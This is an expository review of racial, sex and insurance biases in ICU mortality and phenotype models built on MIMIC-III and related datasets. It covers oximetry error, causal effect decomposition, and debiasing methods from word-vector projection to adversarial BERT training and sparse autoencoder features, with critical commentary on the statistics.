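Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, compared the two methods in 87,971 hospital encounters. They paired the first arterial measurement from each encounter with the closest oximeter reading in the five minutes before it. They defined hidden hypoxaemia as an arterial saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading of 88% or more. The table gives the share of patients with hidden hypoxaemia at each level of oximeter reading.

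| Oximeter reading | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88–92% | 22.8% | 26.1% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| 93–96% | 6.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 97–100% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| All readings | 4.9% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The difference between Black and White patients at readings of 93–96% is much too large to be due to chance, since it is based on 5,454 Black and 15,893 White patients. The figures for Hispanic and Asian patients are less certain. Patients with hidden hypoxaemia also died more often than those without it (20.6% against 14.7% among Black patients, and 26.1% against 15.0% among White patients). This does not show that the wrong readings caused the deaths, because severe illness can make an oximeter less accurate.

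MIMIC-III supplied 2.3% of the measurements and MIMIC-IV supplied 5%. The rest came from eICU and two hospital systems in Atlanta. The records did not include the oximeter's brand, so some of the racial difference could reflect which hospitals used which devices.

Doctors also tested patients unequally, ordering an arterial measurement in 5.6% of encounters with White patients, 3.4% with Asian patients, 2.8% with Black patients and 1.9% with Hispanic patients. Wong and colleagues think that less testing may have left some hidden hypoxaemia undetected in the minority groups. The opposite bias is possible if doctors tested Black patients only when they looked especially ill. The organ-failure scores of tested patients were similar across groups, which is evidence against this, but more than half of the encounters had no score.

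### Keeping, replacing or erasing the reading

Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, measured how oximeter error affects prediction models. They used 163,396 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements from 34,252 patients in MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU combined. They trained each model twice on the same patients, changing only whether it used the oximeter reading or the arterial value.

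When the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model using the arterial value detected 63% of deaths, compared with 59% for the model using the oximeter reading. The overestimates made patients look healthier than they were. When the oximeter read too low, the model using its reading detected more deaths. AUROC barely changed, so the error seems to have mainly moved patients across the decision threshold.

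Martins and colleagues found no significant loss of performance for Black patients as a group. Only 3.8% of Black patients had hidden hypoxaemia, compared with 2.8% of White patients, so even a large effect on the Black patients who had it would hardly change the group's overall recall. The models also received laboratory values and organ-failure scores, which may have made up for misleading oxygen readings.

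The experiment corrects only the model's input. Doctors could see the oximeter readings when they treated these patients. If a falsely high reading delayed treatment and the patient died, that death is in the data for both models.

Most hospitals could not simply replace the oximeter reading with an arterial measurement, which requires drawing blood from an artery. A model that needed this measurement would work only for patients whom doctors had chosen to test, and in Wong and colleagues' data, doctors tested White patients twice as often as Black patients. Using arterial measurements would therefore remove the oximeter's error but introduce a difference in care.

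Erasing the racial difference from the reading has unpredictable effects. The invented averages below show three situations.

| Cause of the difference | True saturation, groups 1 and 2 | Overestimate, groups 1 and 2 | Oximeter reading, groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 94% and 95% | 1 and 1 | 95% and 96% |
| Instrument error | 94% and 94% | 1 and 2 | 95% and 96% |
| Both, in opposite directions | 95% and 94% | 1 and 2 | 96% and 96% |

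A method that makes the two groups' average readings equal removes a real difference in health in the first row and corrects the average error in the second. The readings are identical in these two rows, so no method that uses only the readings can distinguish them. In the third row, the average readings are already equal, so the method changes nothing, and patients in group 2 still look healthier than they are.

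*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* reports a pattern similar to the third row at one large teaching hospital. When 748 adults with COVID-19 moved to intensive care, their oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but their median arterial saturation was 94.4% for White patients, 93.0% for Black patients and those of mixed ethnicity, and 91.6% for Indian and Pakistani patients. Treatment can also make readings converge because, as *Detecting Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry and Modelling Its Impact* points out, clinicians adjust a patient's oxygen supply to keep the reading within a target range.

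Even when instrument error is the only cause of a difference between racial groups, equalizing their average pulse-oximeter readings leaves most of the error uncorrected. Wong and colleagues found only small average differences between racial groups in true oxygen saturation at a given reading, but a minority of patients had large errors. Lowering every Black patient's reading by one point would leave a reading that was eight points too high still seven points too high, and would make accurate readings one point too low.

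Removing oxygen saturation is not realistic either. Velichkovska and colleagues, who predicted race from vital signs in eICU, argue that vital signs are too important to clinical decisions to leave out. They suggest using recorded race to audit models instead.

### Mistrust and end-of-life care in MIMIC-III

Unequal care is harder to measure because no device records how staff and patients get along. *Modeling Mistrust in End-of-Life Care* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2018) tried to infer patients' mistrust of their doctors from MIMIC-III. It searched the notes from 48,273 hospital admissions for statements that the patient had not followed medical advice, and found them in 464.

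They then trained a logistic regression to predict these 464 admissions from 620 yes-or-no items in the bedside charts, such as whether staff had restrained the patient, held a family meeting or recorded pain. They used the predicted probability as each patient's mistrust score. Agitation, severe pain and a lack of readiness for education raised the score most, while being alert, calm or free of pain lowered it.

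Boag and colleagues measured how long patients received mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They studied Black and White patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice or skilled nursing facility. They first compared Black patients with White patients, then compared the patients with the highest mistrust scores with the rest, keeping the group sizes the same. For ventilation, each comparison had 510 patients in the smaller group and 4,811 in the larger one.

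| Difference in median duration | Ventilation | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients compared with White patients | 9 hours longer (p = 0.005) | 3 hours longer (p = 0.12) |
| Highest mistrust scores compared with the rest | 36 hours longer (p < 0.0001) | 11 hours longer (p < 0.0001) |

Black patients also had higher median mistrust scores (p = 0.003). Boag and colleagues suggest that patients who distrust their doctors may suspect the motives behind a recommendation to limit treatment and insist that treatment continue.

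The racial difference in ventilation is reasonably well supported, though the comparison did not adjust for age or diagnosis. The evidence that mistrust explains the difference is much weaker. The second comparison is between patients at the extreme end of a score and everyone else, which tends to produce a larger gap than comparing two broad groups. It would be better to test whether the racial gap shrinks among patients with similar scores, but the paper does not do this.

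The score may also partly reflect treatment, because doctors often sedate patients on ventilators, and sedated patients are not alert. Boag and colleagues argue that the score does not simply measure illness, because its correlation with the severity score OASIS was only 0.095. But OASIS describes the first day in intensive care, so the low correlation does not rule out an effect of later illness or long ventilation. Boag and colleagues also acknowledge that some patients fail to follow medical advice because they cannot get their prescriptions.

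Such differences in care affect the outcome label as well as the inputs. Because of the mortality task's 48-hour minimum stay and its in-hospital label, the decision to continue or stop treatment can determine whether a dying patient enters the dataset and whether they count as a death. In this invented example, 100 patients in each group have the same fatal illness:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
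| Stop treatment and die within 48 hours | 30 | 15 |
| Leave for a hospice after 48 hours | 20 | 5 |
| Die in hospital after 48 hours | 50 | 80 |
| Patients in the mortality dataset | 70 | 85 |
| Recorded death rate | 71% | 94% |

A model trained on these records would predict a higher risk of death for group 2, although every patient in both groups is dying. The real effect could also be the opposite, since prolonged treatment may keep some patients alive long enough to move to a nursing facility. Black patients in the benchmark cohort had a lower recorded death rate than White patients, so other differences must outweigh any such increase.

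### Direct, indirect and confounded effects

Causal analysis tries to divide a difference in outcomes among the paths that produce it. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, did this for deaths in intensive care. They compared White with Black patients in MIMIC-IV, and non-Indigenous with Indigenous patients in Australian hospitals that report to a database covering Australia and New Zealand.

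They sorted the variables into two kinds. Confounders, such as age and sex, may be associated with race without being caused by it. Mediators (M) are variables that race may influence and that in turn affect survival: chronic illness, the reason for admission and the severity of illness. In MIMIC-IV, let w stand for White and b for Black. Y(w, M(b)) is whether a patient would die if they were White but their mediators had the values they would have had as a Black patient. Writing E for the average, the three effects are

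direct = E[Y(w, M(b)) − Y(b, M(b)) | A = b]

indirect = E[Y(w, M(w)) − Y(w, M(b)) | A = b]

confounded = E[Y(w, M(w)) | A = w] − E[Y(w, M(w)) | A = b].

The direct effect is the change in the death rate when race changes and the mediators stay fixed. The indirect effect is the change when only the mediators change. The confounded effect compares the two groups as if everyone were White, so it captures differences such as age. The three effects add up to the observed difference in death rates. Positive values in the table mean more deaths in the majority group.

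| | White compared with Black, MIMIC-IV | Non-Indigenous compared with Indigenous, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 38,844 | 1,035,890 |
| Observed difference in death rate | +0.8 points | −0.4 points |
| Confounded effect | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Indirect effect | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Direct effect | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The observed differences in death rates have opposite signs in the two countries, but each component has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, which lowered their death rate, but they also had more chronic illness and more unplanned admissions, which raised it. Among comparable patients, those from the minority group were more likely to survive.

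This last result does not mean that hospitals treated minority patients better, because a direct effect includes every influence that the measured mediators miss. Plečko and colleagues think the most likely influence is admission. If a group has poor access to primary care, more of its members end up in intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment could have prevented, and many of these cases are milder.

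For example, suppose 20% of severe cases and 5% of mild cases die in every group. In one group, 100 severe and 50 mild cases are admitted to intensive care, and 15% of these patients die. In another, 100 severe and 150 mild cases are admitted, and 11% die. If the severity score does not distinguish severe from mild cases, the analysis will show a protective direct effect for the second group, even though each patient's risk depends only on illness.

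Plečko and colleagues could test this idea in Australia because the database receives data from 98% of the country's intensive-care units, so admissions can be compared with the whole population. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely after planned surgery. The survival advantage tended to be larger where the excess of admissions was larger, with a correlation of 0.45 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.68). This correlation is moderate support for the idea, because it is based on only 12 combinations of age group and admission type and does not account for how common each disease was.

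MIMIC-IV has no matching population, so the same test cannot be run there. Black survivors were more likely than White survivors to return to intensive care, which fits the explanation but does not confirm it. Sarkar and colleagues found that OASIS overestimated deaths more for Black than for White patients in MIMIC-III, which admission could also help explain. Both results show fewer deaths among Black patients than their measured illness would suggest, but they are not independent because the two databases overlap.

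The estimates of all three effects assume that no important common cause is missing, but MIMIC-IV has no measure of income or neighbourhood. Plečko and colleagues argue that including such a measure would make the direct effect larger, since poverty raises the risk of death and is more common in the minority group. They also checked that the results did not depend on patients with very unusual combinations of characteristics.

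Calling age a confounder is partly a modelling choice. Plečko and colleagues suggest that minority patients reach intensive care younger because of worse chronic health or poorer access to primary care. If so, the age difference is a result of disadvantage, and some of the effect attributed to confounding should be counted as indirect.

### Oximetry and ventilation

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, isolated a narrower path: from race to oxygen measurements to mechanical ventilation. They separated the oxygen measurements (V) from the other mediators, which included laboratory values and other vital signs. The effect they estimated is

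E[Y(b)] − E[Y(b, V(w, M(b)))],

where Y is now either whether a patient received ventilation or how long the first period of it lasted. The first term is the average outcome if patients were Black. The second keeps everything the same except the oxygen measurements, which take the values expected for a White patient with the same other measurements. With C for the confounders, which were age, sex and health before intensive care, Zhang and colleagues estimate the second term as

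Σ E[Y | A = b, M = m, V = v, C = c] × P(v | A = w, m, c) × P(m | A = b, c) × P(c),

summed over all values of m, v and c.

| Database | Admissions | Effect on share ventilated (95% interval) | Effect on duration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 37,222 | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 4,897 | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

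Through this path, being Black made ventilation very slightly less likely but made it last longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely on much more than oxygen saturation when deciding whether to ventilate a patient.

The intervals look too narrow, especially for the MIMIC-IV sample, which has fewer than 5,000 admissions, only a minority of them of Black patients. They may measure the uncertainty of the average over the 500 resampled datasets rather than the uncertainty of the effect itself. If so, the correct intervals would be about 22 (the square root of 500) times as wide, and the estimate of 7.4 hours would have a margin of error of about 11 hours.

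The effect also includes more than device error, because V contains the oximeter reading, the arterial saturation and the difference between them. A real difference in lung function would therefore count as part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be identified from the data if an unmeasured cause influences both the oxygen measurements and the other mediators. Poor circulation is an obvious candidate, because it can distort oximeter readings and also change laboratory results.

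Supplemental oxygen may depend on the oximeter more directly than ventilation does. According to Ganga in *Health Care Disparities*, Gottlieb and colleagues found that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients in intensive care received less supplemental oxygen than White patients, but that race no longer predicted how much oxygen a patient received after they adjusted for the gap between oximeter and blood measurements. Zhang and colleagues caution that this kind of analysis leaves out other mediators. In their own ventilation data, leaving them out could exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction.

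### Age and sex compared with race and insurance

Doctors accept much of the information in a patient's age as clinically relevant. Older patients are less able to recover from the same illness, which is why the OASIS severity score includes age. Removing the remaining traces of age from the MIMIC-III benchmark model's representation would probably make the model underestimate Medicare patients' risk even more.

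Sex is a weak predictor of death in MIMIC-III, but it can help a model interpret other values because normal haemoglobin and creatinine levels differ between women and men. Not all differences by age or sex are physiological, however. Doctors may treat older patients less aggressively, and Plečko and colleagues cite earlier research in which differences in who was admitted to intensive care also affected comparisons between women and men.

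Race is harder to justify as a clinical variable. It is an administrative label that stands in for skin colour, ancestry, income, neighbourhood and experience of discrimination, and a model may need to treat each of these differently. Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains the survival advantage they found, because it appeared in two populations with very different ancestry and mainly in medical admissions. A biological advantage should also have appeared after surgery.

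Insurance type is not a physiological trait, but Medicare coverage largely indicates age. Removing insurance information from a model's representation would therefore remove some clinically useful information about age along with any traces of unequal treatment. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing Medicaid patients with privately insured patients of similar age.

### Questions the records cannot settle

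More patients from the same hospital would make these estimates more precise, but several explanations would still fit the data equally well.

| Unsettled question | Outside evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Does a difference in oximeter readings reflect the patients' blood or the device? | Arterial measurements taken on a fixed schedule for all patients, with the device model and measured skin colour |
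| Do Black patients receive longer ventilation because of their own wishes, poor communication or staff decisions? | Interviews or surveys of patients, families and staff during the stay |
| Do fewer deaths at the same measured severity reflect milder illness? | Primary-care records and admission rates for the whole local population |
| Does a hospital test one group less because it needs fewer tests? | Independent reviews of whether each patient needed the test |

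Al-Halawani and colleagues recommend measuring skin colour objectively, because current subjective methods are imprecise. Recorded race is an even rougher substitute. Boag and colleagues regard a survey in the patient's own words as the ideal measure of trust, but MIMIC-III does not contain one.

Whether a model should use a difference between groups depends on how its predictions will be used, even when the cause of the difference is fully known. Suppose researchers established that one group has more kidney failure because its members had poor access to primary care. The kidney failure would still raise a patient's risk of death, and a model that left it out would underestimate that risk. A doctor deciding how closely to monitor the patient needs to know about it. But if a hospital used the same prediction to withhold scarce ventilators from patients with a low chance of survival, the group's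 members, already harmed by poor access to primary care, would also be less likely to get a ventilator.

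## Removing demographic content from representations of clinical notes

Adam and colleagues found with MIMIC-III that deleting explicit mentions of race from clinical notes does not hide a patient's race. Other researchers have therefore tried to remove demographic information from the numerical representations that a model computes from the text, by changing the vectors for single words, the training of a language model, or the internal activations of a trained one.

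### Subtracting a bias direction from word vectors

Many text models begin by looking up a fixed vector for each word, called a word embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, so embeddings also absorb stereotypes. For example, the vector for "nurse" may lie closer to "she" than to "he". In *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020) removed such associations from BioWordVec, a set of biomedical word vectors, and used the modified vectors to make predictions on MIMIC-III.

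The method starts with lists of words that differ mainly in the protected attribute. For sex, the researchers used seven pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". For race, they used 18 sets of four words, such as "black", "white", "asian" and "latino". The racial lists are crude for medical text, where "white" often refers to blood cells and "black" can describe a patient's stool.

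The main directions in which the words of a set differ from one another define a bias subspace. Let b₁ to bₙ be vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span this subspace. The part of a word vector w that lies in it is

w_B = Σ ⟨w, bᵢ⟩ bᵢ,

where ⟨w, bᵢ⟩ is the dot product. The debiased vector is

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖.

In two dimensions, suppose the bias direction is (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). Its component along the bias direction, w_B, is (0.6, 0). Subtracting w_B leaves (0, 0.8), which is rescaled to unit length to give the debiased vector (0, 1). The method applies this formula to words that should be neutral. For listed pairs such as "he" and "she", it instead moves both words so that they are equally far from every neutral word. Later methods of concept erasure apply a related idea to a whole representation.

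A convolutional network then processes up to 1,536 words or word fragments from a patient's notes, starting with the most recent, and estimates the risk. An LSTM makes a separate estimate from the benchmark's 17 variables, and a logistic regression combines the two. Debiasing changes only the text model, so any demographic traces in the measurements remain.

| Model, trained and tested on MIMIC-III | Mortality AUROC | Mortality AUPRC | Average phenotyping AUROC |
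|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 0.841 | 0.489 | 0.771 |
| Notes only, debiased vectors | 0.790 | 0.392 | 0.831 |
| Notes and measurements | 0.886 | 0.582 | 0.829 |
| Notes and measurements, debiased vectors | 0.870 | 0.539 | 0.854 |

Debiasing made the mortality predictions worse and the phenotype predictions better. Both changes are surprisingly large for the removal of a few directions, which suggests that something else changed too. One possible cause is the division in the formula, which rescales every vector to length 1 and so alters how strongly each word affects the network. Chen and colleagues did not test vectors rescaled but not debiased, so their results cannot separate the effect of rescaling from that of removing the directions. Variation between training runs could also explain the changes.

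Editing the notes themselves is a simpler alternative. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021) describes a method that trims gendered words from patient notes, including those in MIMIC-III. Trimming made it much harder for a classifier to predict the patient's sex but barely affected predictions of most health conditions.

### Equalized-odds post-processing

Chen and colleagues compared debiased vectors with a method that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its flags afterwards. Hardt, Price and Srebro designed this method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal recall and false-positive rates across groups.

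As the threshold changes, each group's recall and false-positive rate trace out a curve. A hospital can move each group along its own curve by giving it a separate threshold, but the curves may meet only at the ends, where the model is useless because it flags everyone or no one. The method therefore sets two thresholds for a group, flags every patient above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and tosses a weighted coin for those in between. Randomizing in this way can reach points below the group's curve, where the groups can have the same recall and false-positive rate.

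Suppose that a model has a false-positive rate of 10% in two groups but detects 80% of deaths in group 1 and 60% in group 2. One way to satisfy equalized odds is to cancel a random 26% of the flags in group 1 and to flag a random 3% of that group's unflagged patients. The new rates in group 1 are

recall = 0.80 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.03 ≈ 60%

false-positive rate = 0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 0.03 ≈ 10%.

The groups now have equal rates, but the model misses 20 more of every 100 deaths in group 1 and detects no more in group 2. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the group with the worst predictions limits performance for everyone. They see this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to improve predictions for that group. In medicine, the worse predictions harm patients, and Chen, Johansson and Sontag consider this kind of randomization ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks. Equalizing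 recall alone requires a separate threshold for each group but no randomization.

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) raises the related objection that the weights of the coin differ between groups, so patients in one group cannot get the odds given to another. Unlike debiased word vectors, the method also requires each patient's group at prediction time, and MIMIC-III has no recorded race for about one adult in eight.

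On MIMIC-III, post-processing generally narrowed the differences in recall and false-positive rate more than debiased vectors did, but it lowered AUROC. Part of that loss comes from the way Chen and colleagues applied it. They mostly adjusted yes-or-no flags rather than risk scores, and the AUROC of such flags is only

½ (1 + recall − false-positive rate).

For a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, this gives an AUROC of 0.85, even if the underlying risk score ranks patients much better. When the researchers adjusted the risk scores instead, AUROC fell less, but the differences between groups also narrowed less.

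The debiased vectors gave inconsistent results. For the phenotype the researchers identify as disorders of lipid metabolism, the vectors narrowed the gaps between racial groups and raised AUROC. For mortality, the researchers compared insurance groups using vectors debiased for race, reasoning that race and socioeconomic status are related. Across these groups, the spread in recall widened slightly, while the spread in false-positive rates narrowed. Post-processing narrowed both spreads but greatly lowered AUROC, although it sometimes widened the spreads in the model that used only measurements.

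These comparisons are imprecise. The mortality test set had 3,193 stays and 364 deaths, but only 33 stays by patients who paid for themselves. At the average death rate, this group would have had about four deaths. The researchers measured the gap between the best and worst of six insurance groups, so one or two patients could change it substantially.

Equalized odds cannot identify the cause of a gap, even with unlimited data. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which outcomes, groups and risk scores have the same joint distribution, so no test based on these three variables can distinguish the cases. The best score uses group membership directly in one case, while in the other it uses only a real cause of the outcome that happens to be more common in one group.

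### An audit of a clinical language model

Chen and colleagues debiased word vectors that are the same in every sentence, but BERT computes a new vector for each word from the surrounding text, so correcting a fixed table of vectors is not enough. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) audited a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III notes and then tried to debias it. They started with SciBERT, a version trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the notes to predict hidden words and whether one passage followed another.

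SciBERT already made troubling racial associations before it was trained on any MIMIC-III notes. The researchers had it fill in where a patient who "became belligerent and violent" was sent, using a sentence adapted from a real note. It chose "hospital" when the patient was white or Caucasian and "prison" when the patient was black, African or African American. This is a single example and doesn't measure how often the model makes such associations.

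For sex, they tested many more sentences on eight medical topics and calculated

score = log(p / p_prior),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a male or female word, and p_prior adjusts for how likely the model is to predict that word anyway. Male and female scores differed significantly in two topics for SciBERT and in seven after training on MIMIC-III. In all seven, the male score was higher.

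These associations do not simply reflect how common each condition is among men and women. High blood pressure was one of the seven topics, but the study's own billing data imply that it affected 42% of women and 40% of men. (The table that gives these figures has the columns for men and women the wrong way round, since the overall rates work out only if they are swapped.)

Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on 57 prediction tasks. One was to predict in-hospital mortality from notes written in the first 48 hours. The other 56 came from 28 phenotyping tasks, which they ran once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note. These covered the benchmark's 25 conditions and three broader categories, such as any chronic disease.

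The researchers froze BERT and used its vector for a special marker at the start of each passage as a summary of the passage. A small neural network made the prediction from this vector, the patient's age and three severity scores. The mortality model reached an AUROC of 0.867. The table gives the number of tasks with a statistically significant recall gap. When there were more than two groups, the researchers compared each group with the one that differed from it most.

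| Comparison in MIMIC-III | Tasks with a significant recall gap (of 57) | Share of these gaps favouring the first-named group | Significant after correction for multiple testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 13 | 62% | 6 |
| English speakers and others | 7 | 29% | 1 |
| White and another group | 4 | 75% | 0 |
| Black and another group | 5 | 20% | 2 |
| Hispanic and another group | 7 | 0% | 7 |
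| Asian and another group | 8 | 62% | 6 |
| "Other" race and another group | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Medicare and another group | 33 | 85% | 35 |
| Private insurance and another group | 15 | 7% | 12 |
| Medicaid and another group | 20 | 20% | 19 |

Some gaps favoured minority groups. Recall was higher for people who did not speak English in five of the seven tasks with a language gap, and higher for Asian patients in five of eight. But the language result is weak because only one gap remained significant after the correction, and it favoured English speakers.

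With 57 tests at the 95% level, about three would be significant by chance if the groups did not differ. The counts for White and Black patients are not far above that. The tasks also overlap, since each phenotype appears twice. A correction should only remove findings, but the Medicare count rose from 33 to 35 with correction, so the two columns probably come from different statistical tests.

Many of the insurance gaps seem to come from applying one threshold to groups with different risks. Where flag rates differed significantly for privately insured patients, the model almost always flagged them less often than the comparison group. They also had lower recall in 14 of 15 tasks and fewer false alarms in 39 of 40. A group with lower predicted risks will show this pattern even if the model ranks its patients just as well. Hispanic patients showed the same pattern in every task with a significant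 gap, so these counts cannot show whether the model is worse at telling sick Hispanic patients from healthier ones.

The sex gaps fit this explanation less well. The models had higher recall for men in 8 of 13 tasks, but also fewer false alarms for men in 16 of 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which make any single one harder to predict. For Black and Hispanic patients, they point to lower use of health care. They did not test either explanation and consider it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to separate medical causes from unwanted bias.

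The counts also depend on random choices in training. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) reran about half of the audit 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of the training data. Across these runs, an average of 3.0 of the 29 tasks had a significant recall gap between men and women, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

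In a larger experiment on MIMIC-III, Amir and colleagues trained classifiers with 1,000 pairs of seeds. Models with nearly the same overall AUROC often had very different gaps between groups. Choosing the seed with the smallest gap on validation patients did not help much, because in most tasks that gap had little or no correlation with the gap on test patients. They attribute much of this to the small number of patients in some groups. Their mortality test set had 84 Hispanic and 49 Asian patients.

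### Adversarial debiasing during pretraining

To debias the model, Zhang and colleagues repeated its training on MIMIC-III notes with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the patient's sex from BERT's representation. BERT was trained at the same time to make those predictions fail.

Gradient reversal lets BERT and the adversary learn at the same time. A network normally learns by calculating a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusting the weights to reduce that error. The researchers put a reversal layer J between BERT and the adversary. J passes the representation h forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Training therefore adjusts the adversary's weights to reduce the adversary's error and BERT's weights to increase it.

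BERT reads two passages at a time, so there were two adversaries, a₁ and a₂, which predicted the attributes z₁ and z₂ of the patients the passages described. The total loss was

L = L_adv(a₁(J(h)), z₁) + L_adv(a₂(J(h)), z₂) + L_words + L_next.

The last two terms are BERT's errors in predicting hidden words and in predicting whether one passage follows the other. λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly BERT is trained against the adversaries.

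Representations of text can retain demographic information even when an adversary can do no better than guess it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, demonstrated this with Twitter posts, using dialect as a proxy for race. By the end of training, their adversary was 49% accurate, where chance was 50%. They then froze the text model and trained a new classifier of the same design on its representations. This classifier was 56% accurate on the same posts and nearly 60% on new ones, compared with 64.5% on representations from a model trained without an adversary.

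A new classifier can probably recover information that the adversary could not because it trains on a fixed representation, while the adversary trains on one that changes at every step. The adversary's failure shows only that this particular adversary could not recover the information at that point in training. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and a higher λ. Each helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

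The results on MIMIC-III were no better. After debiasing for sex, a new classifier could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.867, down from 0.917. The researchers also trained separate models to hide language, race and insurance. The table gives the number of tasks with significant gaps before and after each attempt. A parity gap is a difference between groups in the share of patients flagged.

| Attribute removed | Group | Recall gaps, before and after | Parity gaps, before and after |
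|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men and women | 13 → 9 | 25 → 25 |
| Language | English speakers | 7 → 7 | 17 → 20 |
| Race | White | 4 → 6 | 22 → 20 |
| Race | Black | 5 → 7 | 18 → 24 |
| Race | Hispanic | 7 → 6 | 18 → 17 |
| Race | Asian | 8 → 7 | 7 → 4 |
| Race | "Other" | 10 → 11 | 8 → 6 |
| Insurance | Medicare | 33 → 34 | 51 → 49 |
| Insurance | Private | 15 → 14 | 41 → 41 |
| Insurance | Medicaid | 20 → 16 | 31 → 32 |

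The best result was for sex, where the number of recall gaps fell from 13 to 9, but the number of specificity gaps (differences in the share of healthy patients correctly left unflagged) stayed at 20. Retraining alone could explain a fall of four. Amir and colleagues repeated 29 of the 57 tasks. If the other tasks vary as much as those 29, and all vary independently, the total count has a standard deviation of about 1.7, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Training a new language model, which Amir and colleagues did not do, could add more variation.

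Debiasing seems to have changed the direction of the recall gaps for Black patients more than the number of gaps. One of five gaps favoured Black patients before debiasing, and five of seven did afterwards. With so few gaps, this could be due to chance.

Debiasing reduced accuracy only slightly. The mortality AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.860, and the AUPRCs before and after debiasing had a correlation of 0.996 across the 57 tasks. This is only limited reassurance, because a method that removes very little demographic information would probably also remove very little medical information.

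Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The adversaries had only three layers and may have been too weak for a model as large as BERT, but training adversaries of similar size would be impractical. The adversaries also saw only the vector for the opening marker, so the vectors for individual words could still contain demographic information. The researchers also question the aim of removing this information. If a representation contained nothing about sex, predictions based on it alone would satisfy demographic parity, which they consider a problematic goal in medicine. They suggest using an adversary while training for a specific task instead, which would allow other definitions of fairness.

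The objection to demographic parity, though reasonable, does not explain these results. Successfully removing demographic content should have reduced the parity gaps, whether or not smaller gaps are desirable. The gaps in the table's ten rows add up to 238 both before and after the attempted removal.

The experiment's design may also have contributed to the failure. The adversaries worked on the marker's vector from BERT's last layer, whereas the classifiers used its vectors from the last four layers. Training also favored keeping information about sex, because BERT still had to predict hidden words such as "he" and "she", which are common in the notes. Every classifier also received the patient's age as a separate input, so it could have recognized most Medicare patients even if BERT had been perfectly debiased.

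### A race-related feature in a sparse autoencoder

Adversarial training changes a whole model without showing where it stores demographic information. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, tried to find that information and suppress it using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into more interpretable parts.

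As a language model reads, each layer produces a vector of activations h for each word or word fragment. A single number in h usually has no clear meaning, because it contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite h as a combination of a few features from a long list:

h ≈ Wz + b.

Here z contains one number for each feature, about 16,000 in this study, and almost all of them are zero for any given word. Each column of W is one feature's direction in h. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. They can also change its value in z, convert the result back into h and continue running the model. Setting the value to zero is called ablation, and raising it is called steering.

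Ahsan and Wallace studied two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Only one of their experiments used MIMIC-III:

| Experiment | Text used |
|---|---|
| Finding features that predict race | Discharge summaries from MIMIC-III |
| Steering | 500 hospital-course summaries from MIMIC-IV |
| Writing fictional patient descriptions | No patient notes, only the name of a condition |
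| Predicting a patient's risk of a condition | Hospital-course summaries from MIMIC-IV |
| Deciding on pain treatment | 100 pairs of written scenarios from a dataset called Q-Pain |

To find race-related features, the researchers took one discharge summary from each adult MIMIC-III patient recorded as Black or White and noted each feature's highest value in the text. They then trained a logistic regression to predict race from these values. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the most predictive feature responded to "African-American". Used alone, this feature distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

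The feature also responded to gestational hypertension and preterm labour, which are more common among Black patients. More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

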